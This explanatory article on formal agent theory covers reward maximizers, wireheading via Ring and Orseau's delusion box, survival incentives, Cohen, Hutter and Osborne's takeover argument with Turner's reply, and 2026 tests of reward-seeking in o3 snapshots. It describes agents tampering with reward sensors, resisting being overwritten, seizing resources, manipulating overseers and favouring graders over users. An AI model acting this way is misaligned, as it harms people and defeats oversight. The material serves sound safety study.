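# Reward maximizers, utility maximizers and value learners in formal agent theory

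## Agents, histories and objectives

Formal agent theory is the mathematical study of ideal decision-makers. It describes an agent by its beliefs about its surroundings and the quantity whose expected value it maximizes, and ignores how the agent works inside. The beliefs have had a standard treatment since 2000, when the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that starts with almost no knowledge and can in principle learn to act well in a very wide range of worlds. Researchers disagree more about what the agent should maximize. AIXI maximizes a reward signal that it receives from outside. Other researchers have proposed agents that maximize a function of everything they have done and observed, a function of the state of the world as they model it, or a function that they must first learn from evidence. Much of the debate is about whether a very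 capable agent would do what its designers intended or find a shortcut to a high score.

### The agent and its environment

In each cycle, the agent emits an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image. After t cycles, the agent's *interaction history* h is the sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, lets each action depend on the whole history. Most practical work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) assumes instead that some compact "current state" holds all that matters. Hutter avoids that assumption because he has in mind an agent with something like a video camera for an eye, which practically never receives the same input twice.

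The theory assumes that the environment is computable, so it models the environment as a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. The agent does not know which program it faces. A noisy environment needs no separate treatment because it is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic programs.

Before observing anything, the agent gives each possible program q a weight ρ(q), and these weights are its *prior*. The probability of a history is the total weight of all programs that would have produced the history's observations in response to its actions. The agent therefore learns by ruling out programs that would not have produced what it observes and dividing its belief among the rest in proportion to their prior weights.

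The standard prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s on the general problem of prediction. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) presents this as combining two old maxims, Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the facts and Ockham's preference for the simplest one. Simplicity here means low *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million ones has very low complexity because a short program can print it, while a random string of the same length has a complexity of about a million bits because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it. As long as no program is the opening part of another, the weights add up to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities.

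The *horizon* sets how far ahead the agent counts. The simplest choice is a fixed lifetime of m cycles, and another is a discount that shrinks the weight of each later cycle by a constant factor. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that no choice is uniquely right, because someone has to decide how to trade off the near future against the distant one. Hutter uses chess to show why the horizon cannot be too short. If the agent is rewarded only for winning and looks one move ahead, it sees no reward for most of the game and plays terribly. It still plays badly with a finer reward that counts the pieces on the board.

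### How the agent chooses

A *utility function* u assigns a number to each history. Given u, the prior and the horizon, two equations settle what the agent does. The notation here simplifies that of Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, by leaving out the discount:

V(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · V(hao)

V(h) = u(h) + maxₐ V(ha)

The first line gives the value of taking action a after history h. It is an average over the observations o that might follow, weighted by ρ(o | ha), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that would produce o. The second line gives the value of a history as its own utility plus the value of the best next action. At the horizon there is no next action, so V(h) is u(h). The agent computes backwards from the horizon and takes the action with the highest value. Averages and maxima alternate because the agent will see each observation before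 it chooses again. Computer scientists call this scheme *expectimax*.

As a small example of the equations, suppose that only two programs are possible, one 1 bit long and the other 2 bits long. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, which become 2/3 and 1/3 when rescaled to sum to 1. The agent has two levers and acts for two cycles. Each observation is a number, and the utility of a history is the latest number in it. Lever A yields 0.4 under both programs. Lever B yields 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one.

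If the agent pulls A first, it gets 0.4 and learns nothing, since both programs would have produced that observation. In the second cycle the expected reward is 0.4 for A and 1/3 for B, so it pulls A again, for a total of 0.8. If it pulls B first, it sees a 1 with probability 1/3. This rules out the shorter program, so B is certain to yield another 1, for a total of 2. With probability 2/3 it sees a 0, which rules out the longer program, and it pulls A next for a total of 0.4. The expected total from starting with B is therefore (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 0.4), or about 0.93, so the agent pulls B first.

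With a horizon of one cycle, the agent would have pulled A, because 0.4 beats 1/3. With the longer horizon, the information from lever B is worth the lower expected immediate reward, even though the agent's objective includes no separate reward for exploring. The result also depends on the weights. If the longer program were one bit longer, the rescaled weights would be 4/5 and 1/5, starting with B would be worth 0.72, and the agent would stay with A.

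AIXI is this agent with Solomonoff's prior over all programs and a reward as its utility. Each observation has two parts, an ordinary one (such as a camera image) and a number r, the reward, and u(h) is the latest r. AIXI is thus a pure *reward maximizer*, an agent that picks actions to maximize the expected sum of the rewards it will receive. Hutter's reason for having the reward come from the environment is that people will be part of that environment and want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong.

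No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when rewards are averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. But AIXI can do badly in a particular environment, and an ill-chosen prior can keep it following an arbitrary policy, as the "dogmatic prior" described in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does. AIXI is also incomputable, so no computer can run it exactly, and Hutter calls it more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Computers can run approximations, and by 2012 one had learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error without knowing the rules.

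### A chess player with an alterable sensor

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses an example to show why the choice of utility matters. An agent's task is to play chess. A judge watches the board and awards 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the agent learns of the award through a sensor. The agent can also tamper with the sensor so that it reports 1 whatever the judge decides.

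Suppose that the agent expects to win six games in ten and lose the other four, and that tampering takes so long that it loses the game on the clock. For a reward maximizer, playing on is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Tampering is worth 1, because the sum contains only the number that the sensor will deliver, so the agent tampers. A weaker agent whose model of the world did not include its own sensor would never consider tampering and would try to win. On this account, the reward scheme works for moderately capable agents but stops working for very capable ones. Formal treatments often replace the sensor with a *delusion box*, a device in the environment that lets the agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them.

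Researchers call this kind of behavior *wireheading*, which means raising the measured objective by altering the signal or its source instead of doing the intended task. The name goes back to experiments on rats at McGill University, which Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain*. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account. An electrode missed its target in a rat's brain, and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild current. Olds then withheld food from the rat for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. The current came on halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to that point and stopped there every time, without going on to the food. Given a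 lever that delivered the current, a rat pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the power, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

Later experimenters reported rats that starved while they stimulated themselves. More recently, *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* found that rats given current without a break for up to six weeks lost weight at first and then steadily gained it. Those rats got the current whatever they did, though, so the study is better evidence of the harm stimulation does than of what a rat will give up to get it. The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 novella for people hooked on a current to the brain's pleasure centers, and writers on AI adopted it. The electrode supplies the pleasure signal without the food that normally comes with it, much as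 the chess player's altered sensor supplies the signal of the judge's award without the win.

### What an objective can be about

The chess agent has its shortcut because its objective is the sum of the numbers it receives through its sensor. An objective can depend on other things instead, and the same game can illustrate three alternatives.

An *observation-utility maximizer* has a fixed utility function over the whole interaction history, meaning every action and observation so far. Its designer might write a function that gives 1 to a history that ends in a reported win and contains no action that touched the sensor, and −1 to any other finished game. Playing on then has an expected utility of 0.2 and tampering has −1, so the agent plays chess. The designer could instead write a function that adds up the reported rewards, which would make the agent a reward maximizer. The first function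 is hard to write because the designer has to foresee which sequences of limb movements would subvert the sensor.

An agent's objective can also depend on the board itself. A *world-state utility agent* applies its utility function to the state of the world as its own learned model represents it. Winning positions get 1 and losing positions get −1. Tampering leads to a lost position, so it is worth −1 whatever the sensor reports. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people facing Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device in a 1974 thought experiment that offers the most pleasant delusions but makes its occupant useless to the real world. The reward maximizer would enter the machine, while the world-state utility agent would stay out. However, the designer of a world-state utility agent must specify the function by hand in terms of the agent's internal model, which may be as hard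 to read as a neural network. For a goal such as making people happy, even the outline of such a function is unclear.

The objective can also be a utility function that the agent does not yet know. A *value learner* starts with several candidate functions and treats its observations as evidence about which is right. For example, suppose it assigns 90% probability to ordinary chess and 10% to a reversed game in which the checkmated player wins. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, it values delivering checkmate at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and it updates the probabilities after each ruling from the judge. Whether this agent tampers with the sensor depends on its *likelihood*, the assumed probability of each piece of evidence under each candidate. If the likelihood treats every report as accurate, a sensor stuck at 1 after the agent has been checkmated would convince it that the reversed rules are correct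 and that it has won. A likelihood that allowed for broken sensors would prevent that inference. The designer therefore has to specify the likelihood instead of the utility function.

None of this settles which objective an agent should have. The two equations work with any utility function and give no reason to prefer one over another. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a broad class of utility functions over histories and proves that an optimal policy still exists. Negating the chess player's utility function would produce an agent equally skilled at losing. Moving the objective from the sensor to the history, the board or an unknown function changes which shortcuts benefit the agent, but whether it makes the objective any less arbitrary is a separate question.

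## Why a reward maximizer uses the delusion box

The chess agent that tampers with its sensor loses the game on the clock. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, removed this penalty. They gave an agent modeled on AIXI a delusion box, which can rewrite the agent's observations while the agent goes on acting as before, and worked out which objectives would lead it to use the box. Their four agents share the same beliefs and expectimax scheme and differ only in utility function and horizon. The reward maximizer uses the box, as do an agent with a fixed goal and an agent that tries to predict its own observations. A knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using it.

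Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which they describe as less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard also warns that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. The algebra is easy to check. The weaker points are Ring and Orseau's assumptions about what the agent has already learned, and the step from agents that know their environment to agents that must discover it.

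### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment is the ordinary world, which for the chess agent would be the board, the opponent and the judge. The box stands between that world and the agent. In each cycle the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The function d maps O to O, where O is the set of possible observations.

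Each of the agent's actions is a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where d is a program for the delusion box to run and aᵉ is an ordinary action such as moving a pawn. The box passes everything through unchanged until the agent sends a different program. Suppose the inner environment sends a camera image and a reward of 0.3. If the agent has programmed the box to leave the image alone and set the reward to 1, it receives the true image and a reward of 1, and its pawn still moves.

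The box is an abstraction, but Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent in the real world would likely find a similar short circuit, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward, because it has a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings. For simplicity, they assume that the inner environment cannot read d. The box changes only what reaches the agent, unlike reward-function tampering, which alters the rule that computes the reward.

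At the start, the agent does not know that its actions have two parts. Its prior covers many possible worlds, some of which contain a box. As it explores, it may find that certain actions change its observations in a regular way, which rules out worlds without a box and raises the probability of worlds with one. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make this probability as high as their argument needs.

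### The reward maximizer's threshold

Let P be the probability the agent assigns to worlds with a delusion box, and let r be the average reward per cycle it expects in those worlds if it does not use the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

An agent that tells the box to report 1 receives 1 in every cycle if the box exists. If it does not exist, the same action might have any effect at all, but the reward cannot fall below 0. Per cycle, therefore:

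value of using the box ≥ P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P

An agent that leaves the box alone gets r if the box exists. If there is no box, it gets at most 1:

value of leaving it alone ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The agent is sure to prefer the box once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r). Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

If the agent would otherwise earn nothing (r = 0), it uses the box once P, the probability it assigns to there being a box, exceeds 1/2. At r = 0.5 the threshold is 2/3, and at r = 0.9 it is about 0.91. An agent that already earns close to the maximum has little to gain, so it needs to be more certain. But the threshold is below 1 for any r below 1, so enough evidence will take P past it.

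This threshold is the latest point at which the agent starts using the box, and it may well start much earlier. The two bounds rest on assumptions very unfavorable to using the box. They assume that the agent loses all its reward if it tries to program a box that does not exist, and that it earns the maximum in every world without a box if it doesn't try. If a failed attempt instead does nothing, the agent earns r in those worlds either way. Using the box is then worth P + (1 − P)r and leaving it alone is worth r, so the agent gains P(1 − r) by trying, which is positive however small P is. With r = 0.9 and only a 1% chance that a box exists, the gain is 0.001 per cycle on average.

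The derivation does not depend on how the agent forms its beliefs. Hibbard points out that it works for any prior, including AIXI's, and still works if the agent replaces its mixture of programs with the single most probable one. A better model of the world therefore does not protect a reward maximizer from the box and probably helps it find it. Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, would not prevent this behavior either. Hibbard's remedy is a world-state utility agent.

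The word "delusion" is a little misleading, because the reward maximizer has no false belief about the box. It expects to receive a reward of 1, and it does. It can also leave the rest of its observations intact, so it still knows what is happening on the board.

### Goals and predictions

Ring and Orseau's *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once, and 0 at all other times. Each cycle of delay halves the value of success, so reaching the goal after n cycles is worth 2^(−n). The utility function depends only on observations, so the agent reaches its goal when it receives a sequence of observations that counts as success.

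Let s be the length of the shortest such sequence, and let n be the number of actions that the agent would need to reach the goal honestly. With the box, it can feed itself the shortest sequence directly, which is worth at least P × 2^(−s). Without it, the agent can get at most 2^(−n). It therefore uses the box once

P > 2^(s − n)

Suppose a robot's goal is to see three pictures of a finished tower of blocks, and building and photographing the tower takes ten actions. The threshold is 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128, so the robot gives up on building once it thinks there is more than a 0.8% chance of a working box. If the tower took thirty actions, a chance of one in 134 million would be enough. The box becomes more attractive as the task gets harder, and it has no advantage only when building the tower takes as few actions as faking the pictures. These thresholds are far lower than the reward maximizer's,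 partly because the bound credits the goal-seeker with only 2^(−n) in worlds without a box, while the reward maximizer is credited with the maximum reward.

The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, and it always predicts the observation it considers most probable. If it is wrong, the observation that occurred had a probability of at most one half, so the agent rules out at least half of the remaining weight in its beliefs. It never rules out the true program q, which started with weight ρ(q), so it can make at most −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes in total. With Solomonoff's prior, a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe allows at most about 1,000 mistakes.

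To use the box, the agent only needs to know that its world has one. Together, the worlds with a box have more weight than any one of them. If their combined weight were 2^(−20), the agent would need about 20 mistakes to become confident that it had a box, compared with 1,000 to identify its exact world. Once these worlds make up more than half of the surviving weight, the agent programs the box to emit something perfectly predictable, such as an endless string of zeros, because the real observations could only lead to more mistakes.

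This argument is looser than the other two and gives no threshold in P. In a world without randomness, an honest predictor would eventually stop making mistakes, so the gain from the box is also limited. In a noisy world it keeps making mistakes forever, and the advantage of the box grows with the horizon.

Both of these agents have to replace their whole observation, so they can no longer observe the inner environment, whereas the reward maximizer has to replace only one number, the reward.

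### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, using the box has carried no risk for the agent, because nothing in its world can harm it. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau change this by placing the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can both read and overwrite it. In a companion paper, the environment could only read it. Each action now has a third part, the code the agent proposes to run next. The observation that follows includes the code that will actually run, which may be different. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs that code, so the environment can replace the agent's program but cannot slow it down.

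In this setting, Ring and Orseau define a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 in every cycle in which its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. The agent benefits from learning about its surroundings because it can plan around dangers it understands, but it can also stop exploring permanently. Suppose that action 0 erases the agent's program for one cycle and action 1 is harmless. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never tries action 0 again, so it will never find out if the world later changes and action 0 becomes safe.

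A reward maximizer with a box behaves exactly like this survival agent, according to Ring and Orseau, if certain conditions hold:

- The environment can do only two things with the agent's program. It can leave the program as it is or swap it for a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0.
- The part of the observation that is not the reward has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward. The agent can then fake its reward without losing any information.
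- The agent is the optimal one, which already knows its environment and has no need to learn.

The reward maximizer gets a reward of 1 when it runs its original program, which sets the delusion box to 1, and 0 when it runs the simpleton's program. This matches the survival agent's utility function. The two agents also have the same horizon, so they have the same objective and make the same choices. The true reward, which the reward maximizer can still see, does not affect its choices.

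How far this extends beyond the special case is less certain. Ring and Orseau believe that optimal reward maximizers in the real world can behave just like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and they think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to do the same in the limit, but they prove neither claim. The result also depends heavily on the restriction to two programs. Suppose the environment could swap the agent for a different simpleton that only holds the box at 1. The reward would stay at 1, so the agent would have no reason to resist the swap. The *Simpleton Gambit* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, describes a starker version in which an agent can have an extremely high reward if it makes itself unable to do anything else afterwards, and an agent that maximizes utility accepts. A reward maximizer therefore protects its program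 only as far as its reward depends on it.

An agent's drive to survive also depends partly on the range chosen for its rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines death as the chance that no further observation arrives, and shows that agents avoid death if their rewards are positive and seek it if their rewards are negative. Ring and Orseau's rewards run from 0 to 1, so the simpleton's 0 is the worst possible outcome. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the behavior of an agent with a fixed lifespan. But an agent that can die would now receive, say, −0.5 per cycle by working and 0 by being dead. With a delusion box it could hold its reward at 0, which is only as good as death.

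Under threat of being overwritten, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have a problem that the reward maximizer does not, because they need information about the world to survive and the box cuts them off from it. Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeker either to pursue its goal honestly or to look first for a safe state in which it can use the box undisturbed for long enough. It might reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The prediction-seeker can either watch for danger and make mistakes or ignore danger and make none, and they suspect that it would find the box appealing. These are informed guesses, and Ring and Orseau say that the goal-seeker's behavior depends heavily on the goal.

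More recent work on agents that are part of their environment aims to be more rigorous. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state precisely how researchers commonly say AIXI fails in this setting, and to prove that these failures occur. They focus on a variant of AIXI that predicts actions and observations together as a single sequence.

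### Why the comparison with drugs misleads

Ring and Orseau compare a reward maximizer that uses the delusion box to a drug user. The comparison makes the agent sound harmless, since one might expect it to sit and enjoy its reward, but they note that the agent, unlike the human, can still reason and receive information. They see a closer resemblance to drug users in the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, which blind themselves.

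In a paper from the same 2011 conference, Daniel Dewey objected to the comparison on other grounds. Pleasure tends to satisfy people and make them less active, but an agent that has taken control of its own reward is still maximizing its expected future reward. To protect that reward, it would keep acquiring resources such as energy and space and guard itself against interference. Dewey concluded that a very intelligent agent of this kind could do people great harm.

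The survival result allows a rough estimate of how much a self-rewarding agent gains from protecting itself. Suppose that the agent gives itself the maximum reward of 1 in each cycle, has a horizon of 100 cycles, and faces a 1% chance per cycle that someone will shut it down or rewrite it. Its expected total reward is about 63. If it can gather enough resources to cut that risk to 0.1%, the total rises to about 95. Doing its assigned task well adds nothing because its reward is already at the maximum, so it can gain only by becoming more secure. The formal model does not describe how much the agent's pursuit of security would harm other people.

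### Earlier warnings

Hutter discussed the possibility in 2003. He warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening the people who teach them. He regarded this as a problem with any intelligence superior to humans, not just AIXI. Where there are no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack into its reward feedback. But Hutter thought that it would "probably resist", because the hack was unlikely to help it survive in the long term, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of their long-term consequences.

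Hutter's argument that a reward maximizer would decline to hack its reward holds only if the hack shortens the agent's life enough. An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per cycle from honest work over 1,000 cycles expects 500 in total. It would decline a hack that gives 1 per cycle but destroys it after 100 cycles, because the total would be only 100. It would accept the hack if it could survive for more than 500 cycles. The delusion box does not shorten the agent's life at all, since a reward maximizer that uses it still sees the world and can still avoid danger. Hutter's argument therefore rules out shortcuts that harm the agent as hard drugs would, but gives no reason to resist a shortcut without side effects.

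According to LessWrong, which cites a January 2005 post on the SL4 mailing list, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would be able to find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau contributed a model in which one can calculate when the agent switches to the delusion box.

### A demonstration on a small grid

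*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents software that runs approximations of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. In its wireheading demonstration, the agent moves around a small maze of tiles, looking for a dispenser that gives out rewards. If the agent steps on a particular tile, it changes its own sensors so that every later observation carries the largest reward the program allows, about 10^16.

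The agent plans six steps ahead and at first explores normally. When the special tile comes within six steps, it stops looking for the dispenser and heads straight for the tile. Once there, it has no incentive to do anything useful, because every action brings the same enormous reward.

Aslanides designed the demonstration as an illustration, and it leaves out the hardest part of Ring and Orseau's argument. The agent heads for the tile before it has ever stepped on it, so its model of the maze must already include what the tile does, and it does not have to discover this by exploring. The decision is also trivial because the tile's reward of 10^16 is larger than anything the dispenser could give.

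An agent can fail to discover what its environment contains. Elsewhere in his thesis, Aslanides gave an agent a prior on which the neighboring squares were very probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It would lose 1 point per step by waiting in the corner, so it waited there for the whole run and never learned that there were no traps. An agent with similar beliefs would not find a delusion box either, so Ring and Orseau's assumption that the agent has explored enough excludes such agents.

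The agent is idle at the end of the wireheading demonstration because all its actions are equally good. Nothing in the maze can take its reward away, since no one can repair its sensors or switch it off, so it has nothing to guard against. Its idleness is therefore not evidence against Dewey.

The demonstration also assumes that the agent cares about the reward number. In Aslanides's software, a reward-seeking agent and a knowledge-seeking agent differ only in the one line of code that defines the utility function.

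## Whether an agent trained on reward comes to seek the reward signal

Ring and Orseau define their reward maximizer as an agent that maximizes the reward it receives, so it uses the delusion box. Engineers rarely write an objective into an AI system this way. They train a program with rewards, and nobody directly specifies the objective of the resulting agent. The delusion-box result applies to that agent only if learning from reward turns it into something like a reward maximizer.

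*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues that an agent trained on reward would come to seek the reward signal if it were sufficiently capable and planned for the long term. The same year, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the usual training methods do not generally produce agents that want reward. Experiments on language models in 2026 have begun to test these claims.

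### Two explanations of the same rewards

Suppose the chess player has finished a thousand honest games, and its sensor has always passed on the judge's award correctly. The task hypothesis is that its reward depends on the result of the game, and the signal hypothesis is that its reward depends on the number the sensor delivers. Each past reward was equally probable under both hypotheses, so the agent's relative confidence in them is the same as at the start, and more honest games would not change it.

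The agent can learn more only by making the result and the signal come apart. As before, it can fix the sensor at 1, but this takes so long that it loses the game. Under the task hypothesis it would then receive −1, and under the signal hypothesis 1. Let w be the probability it gives the signal hypothesis, let m be the number of games left, and let honest play be worth 0.2 per game. If the test confirms the signal hypothesis, the agent goes on tampering and collects m in total. If not, it has lost one game and plays honestly from then on, for a total of −1 + 0.2(m − 1). Testing therefore beats never testing when

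w·m + (1 − w)(0.2m − 1.2) > 0.2m

which simplifies to

w > 1.2 / (0.8m + 1.2)

With one game left, the agent needs to be more than 60% confident in the signal hypothesis before it tampers. With 100 games left, 1.5% is enough, and with 1,000 games left, 0.15% is enough. A long-term planner will test a hypothesis it considers very unlikely because it can use the result in all the remaining games.

The test would favor the signal hypothesis, since the reward reaches the agent through a physical channel. From then on the agent gains by controlling that channel and by stopping people from repairing it. Cohen and Hutter concluded in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of energy, which the agent would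 take until people had none left to grow food. Dewey had already expected self-rewarding agents to gather resources. Cohen and his coauthors added an account of how an agent could come to behave this way without being told what reward is.

### Six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition, Cohen estimated how likely each was to fail, deliberately leaning toward optimism.

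**The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.** Cohen's example is an agent that talks to a depressed patient. It could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it guessed the causes of the depression at least as well. The most serious objection, from Turner, is that an agent might be excellent at guessing what is wrong with a patient but never consider where its own reward comes from, because it is not trying to get reward.

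**The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.** This leads the chess player to run its test. However, designers can build capable agents without this property, and Cohen himself has designed one that is pessimistic about what it does not know. Developers also often penalize a system for straying far from human behavior, which could unintentionally have the same effect. Cohen allowed a 40% chance that the assumption fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents, but he expected imitating people to become much less useful once machines outperform them.

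**The agent has no large built-in bias against the signal hypothesis.** In the chess calculation, this means that w does not start out tiny, but a prior that favors simplicity could make it tiny. Cohen conceded that an agent that has only seen chessboards would probably dismiss the signal hypothesis, because a world that is just a chessboard has a much shorter description than a planet with a computer on it and a memory cell that records who won. If the signal hypothesis took 20 more bits to describe, Solomonoff's prior would make it about a million times less likely than the task hypothesis, and the chess player would need more than 1.5 million games left to play for testing to be worthwhile.

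Cohen replied that most economically useful work happens in the physical world, so a useful agent has to model that world anyway, and including the sensor adds little to the description. This is a good answer for an agent that runs a factory, but a weaker one for systems that work entirely on mathematics or board games.

**The argument assumes that the agent can test the two hypotheses against each other with little sacrifice, according to both.** This assumption fails for an agent with a short horizon, as the one-game case shows, and for an agent that stops learning before it is put to use, because it could not act on the result. Cohen accepted both exceptions but expected many developers to want agents that plan far ahead and keep learning. He also thought people would find it hard to be sure that no such test exists, since they would have to rule out every plan that a cleverer agent might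 find.

If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. This principle puts the burden of proof on people who think the reward channel is secure. A skeptic can fairly reply that failing to prove something impossible is a poor reason to think it likely. Physical confinement can also provide an argument that the agent cannot interfere with the reward channel. Cohen has proposed sealing the agent and its human operator in a box together until the task ends, with tripwires that end it early if the seal is in danger. He doubted that many developers would do this unless the law required it.

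**A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in a game, if winning is possible.** It may not be possible against people, who start with control of the power stations and the hardware, because a large enough head start can make a game unwinnable even for a much better player. Cohen treated the assumption as close to a definition, because by "dangerously advanced" AI he meant AI capable of taking over the world.

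A single agent for which all six assumptions hold would be enough for the catastrophe. Cohen therefore gave only a 10% chance that at least one assumption would fail for every such agent if ten or more groups ran very advanced agents without trying to avoid the problem.

### Turner's objection

Turner's argument starts from how training works. In the simplest *policy-gradient* method, called REINFORCE, an agent's policy is a function π with adjustable parameters θ, which gives each action a a probability in each situation s. After an action that earned reward r, the training program changes the parameters:

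θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely, and α is a small step size. The reward r only scales the change. The policy does not receive r as an input and need not contain anything that predicts it. Turner describes reward as chiseling patterns of thought into the network. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, whether or not that computation had anything to do with reward.

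In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would choose the reward for eating a pizza over the pizza itself. An agent can earn a lot of reward by eating pizzas without having this preference. Likewise, if the chess player never tampered with its sensor during training, no update made tampering more likely. The updates strengthened whatever won games, so the resulting agent might care about checkmate.

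In a note of September 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without having it plan through a model of the world. AIXI and other agents that choose actions by predicting their reward fall outside that limit, because they are reward maximizers by construction. Cohen's argument is about planners with a learned model of the world. The two positions are therefore compatible, and the remaining disagreement is about whether the training Turner describes eventually produces the kind of planner Cohen describes.

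### Replies to Turner

Cohen thinks an agent trained on reward must come to seek the reward signal if it is to do well across many kinds of task. Suppose training repeatedly puts an agent in unfamiliar video games and lets it play each one 50 times. A good player would use the first attempts to work out what produces points and the rest to produce them. Cohen's critics answered that people do this by starting with expectations about what counts as success and revising them. He replied that when reward measures success, looking for the source of success is the same as looking for the source of reward. In Cohen's view, an agent that has found this strategy useful in games would at least consider it elsewhere and discover that it works there too.

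The last step is the doubtful one. A video game shows its score on the screen, where the policy can observe it, but the policy never observes the training reward in the update rule above. An agent could learn to work out the scoring of any game it meets and still not seek the reward that its developers use to train it. Its strategy would have to carry over from visible scores to a training process that it can only infer. The video game example does not settle whether learned behavior would generalize in this way.

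Cohen's critics also point out that people learn partly through dopamine, yet most do not devote their lives to it. They take this as a sign that learning from reward does not make a creature want reward. Cohen objected that this would matter only if people got all their goals from reinforcement, and they plainly do not. Sexual attraction, for instance, arises before any experience that could have rewarded it. His critics doubt that genes could directly attach a feeling to a concept the brain has to learn, such as death, but Cohen thinks attraction shows that genes do something similar. He seems right that the human case is weak evidence about pure reinforcement learners, though the policy-gradient argument does not depend on it.

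The writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms and that Turner's exception is narrow. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by that exchange, asks for proofs, or at least experiments, that would show which algorithms have reward as their target.

### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

Cheating on a task is not enough to show that a model seeks reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, where a model gets high reward through actions its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, where it reasons about what will earn high reward and acts on that. A well-known program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of reward. A model that would fake the results of a software test if it expected to get away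 with it, but does the work properly because it expects the grader to notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

In the second case, the model's behavior does not reveal reward-seeking, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believe about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. If a model's behavior changes to match its new beliefs about what the grader rewards, the model was tracking the grader.

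Højmark and colleagues further trained copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy might read news articles, memos and papers describing a grader that prefers one style of computer code and users who prefer another, while a second copy would read documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the two copies measures how far the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. Each copy read about 20 million tokens (word fragments). The researchers did not just state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe them, or might take them for a test and act accordingly.

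The documents had to describe the grader and users as disagreeing, because when the documents in early trials described only one party, models guessed that the others agreed with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favored a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favor it too. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

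They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which did not include safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law. Little changed when the conflict did not involve the grader.

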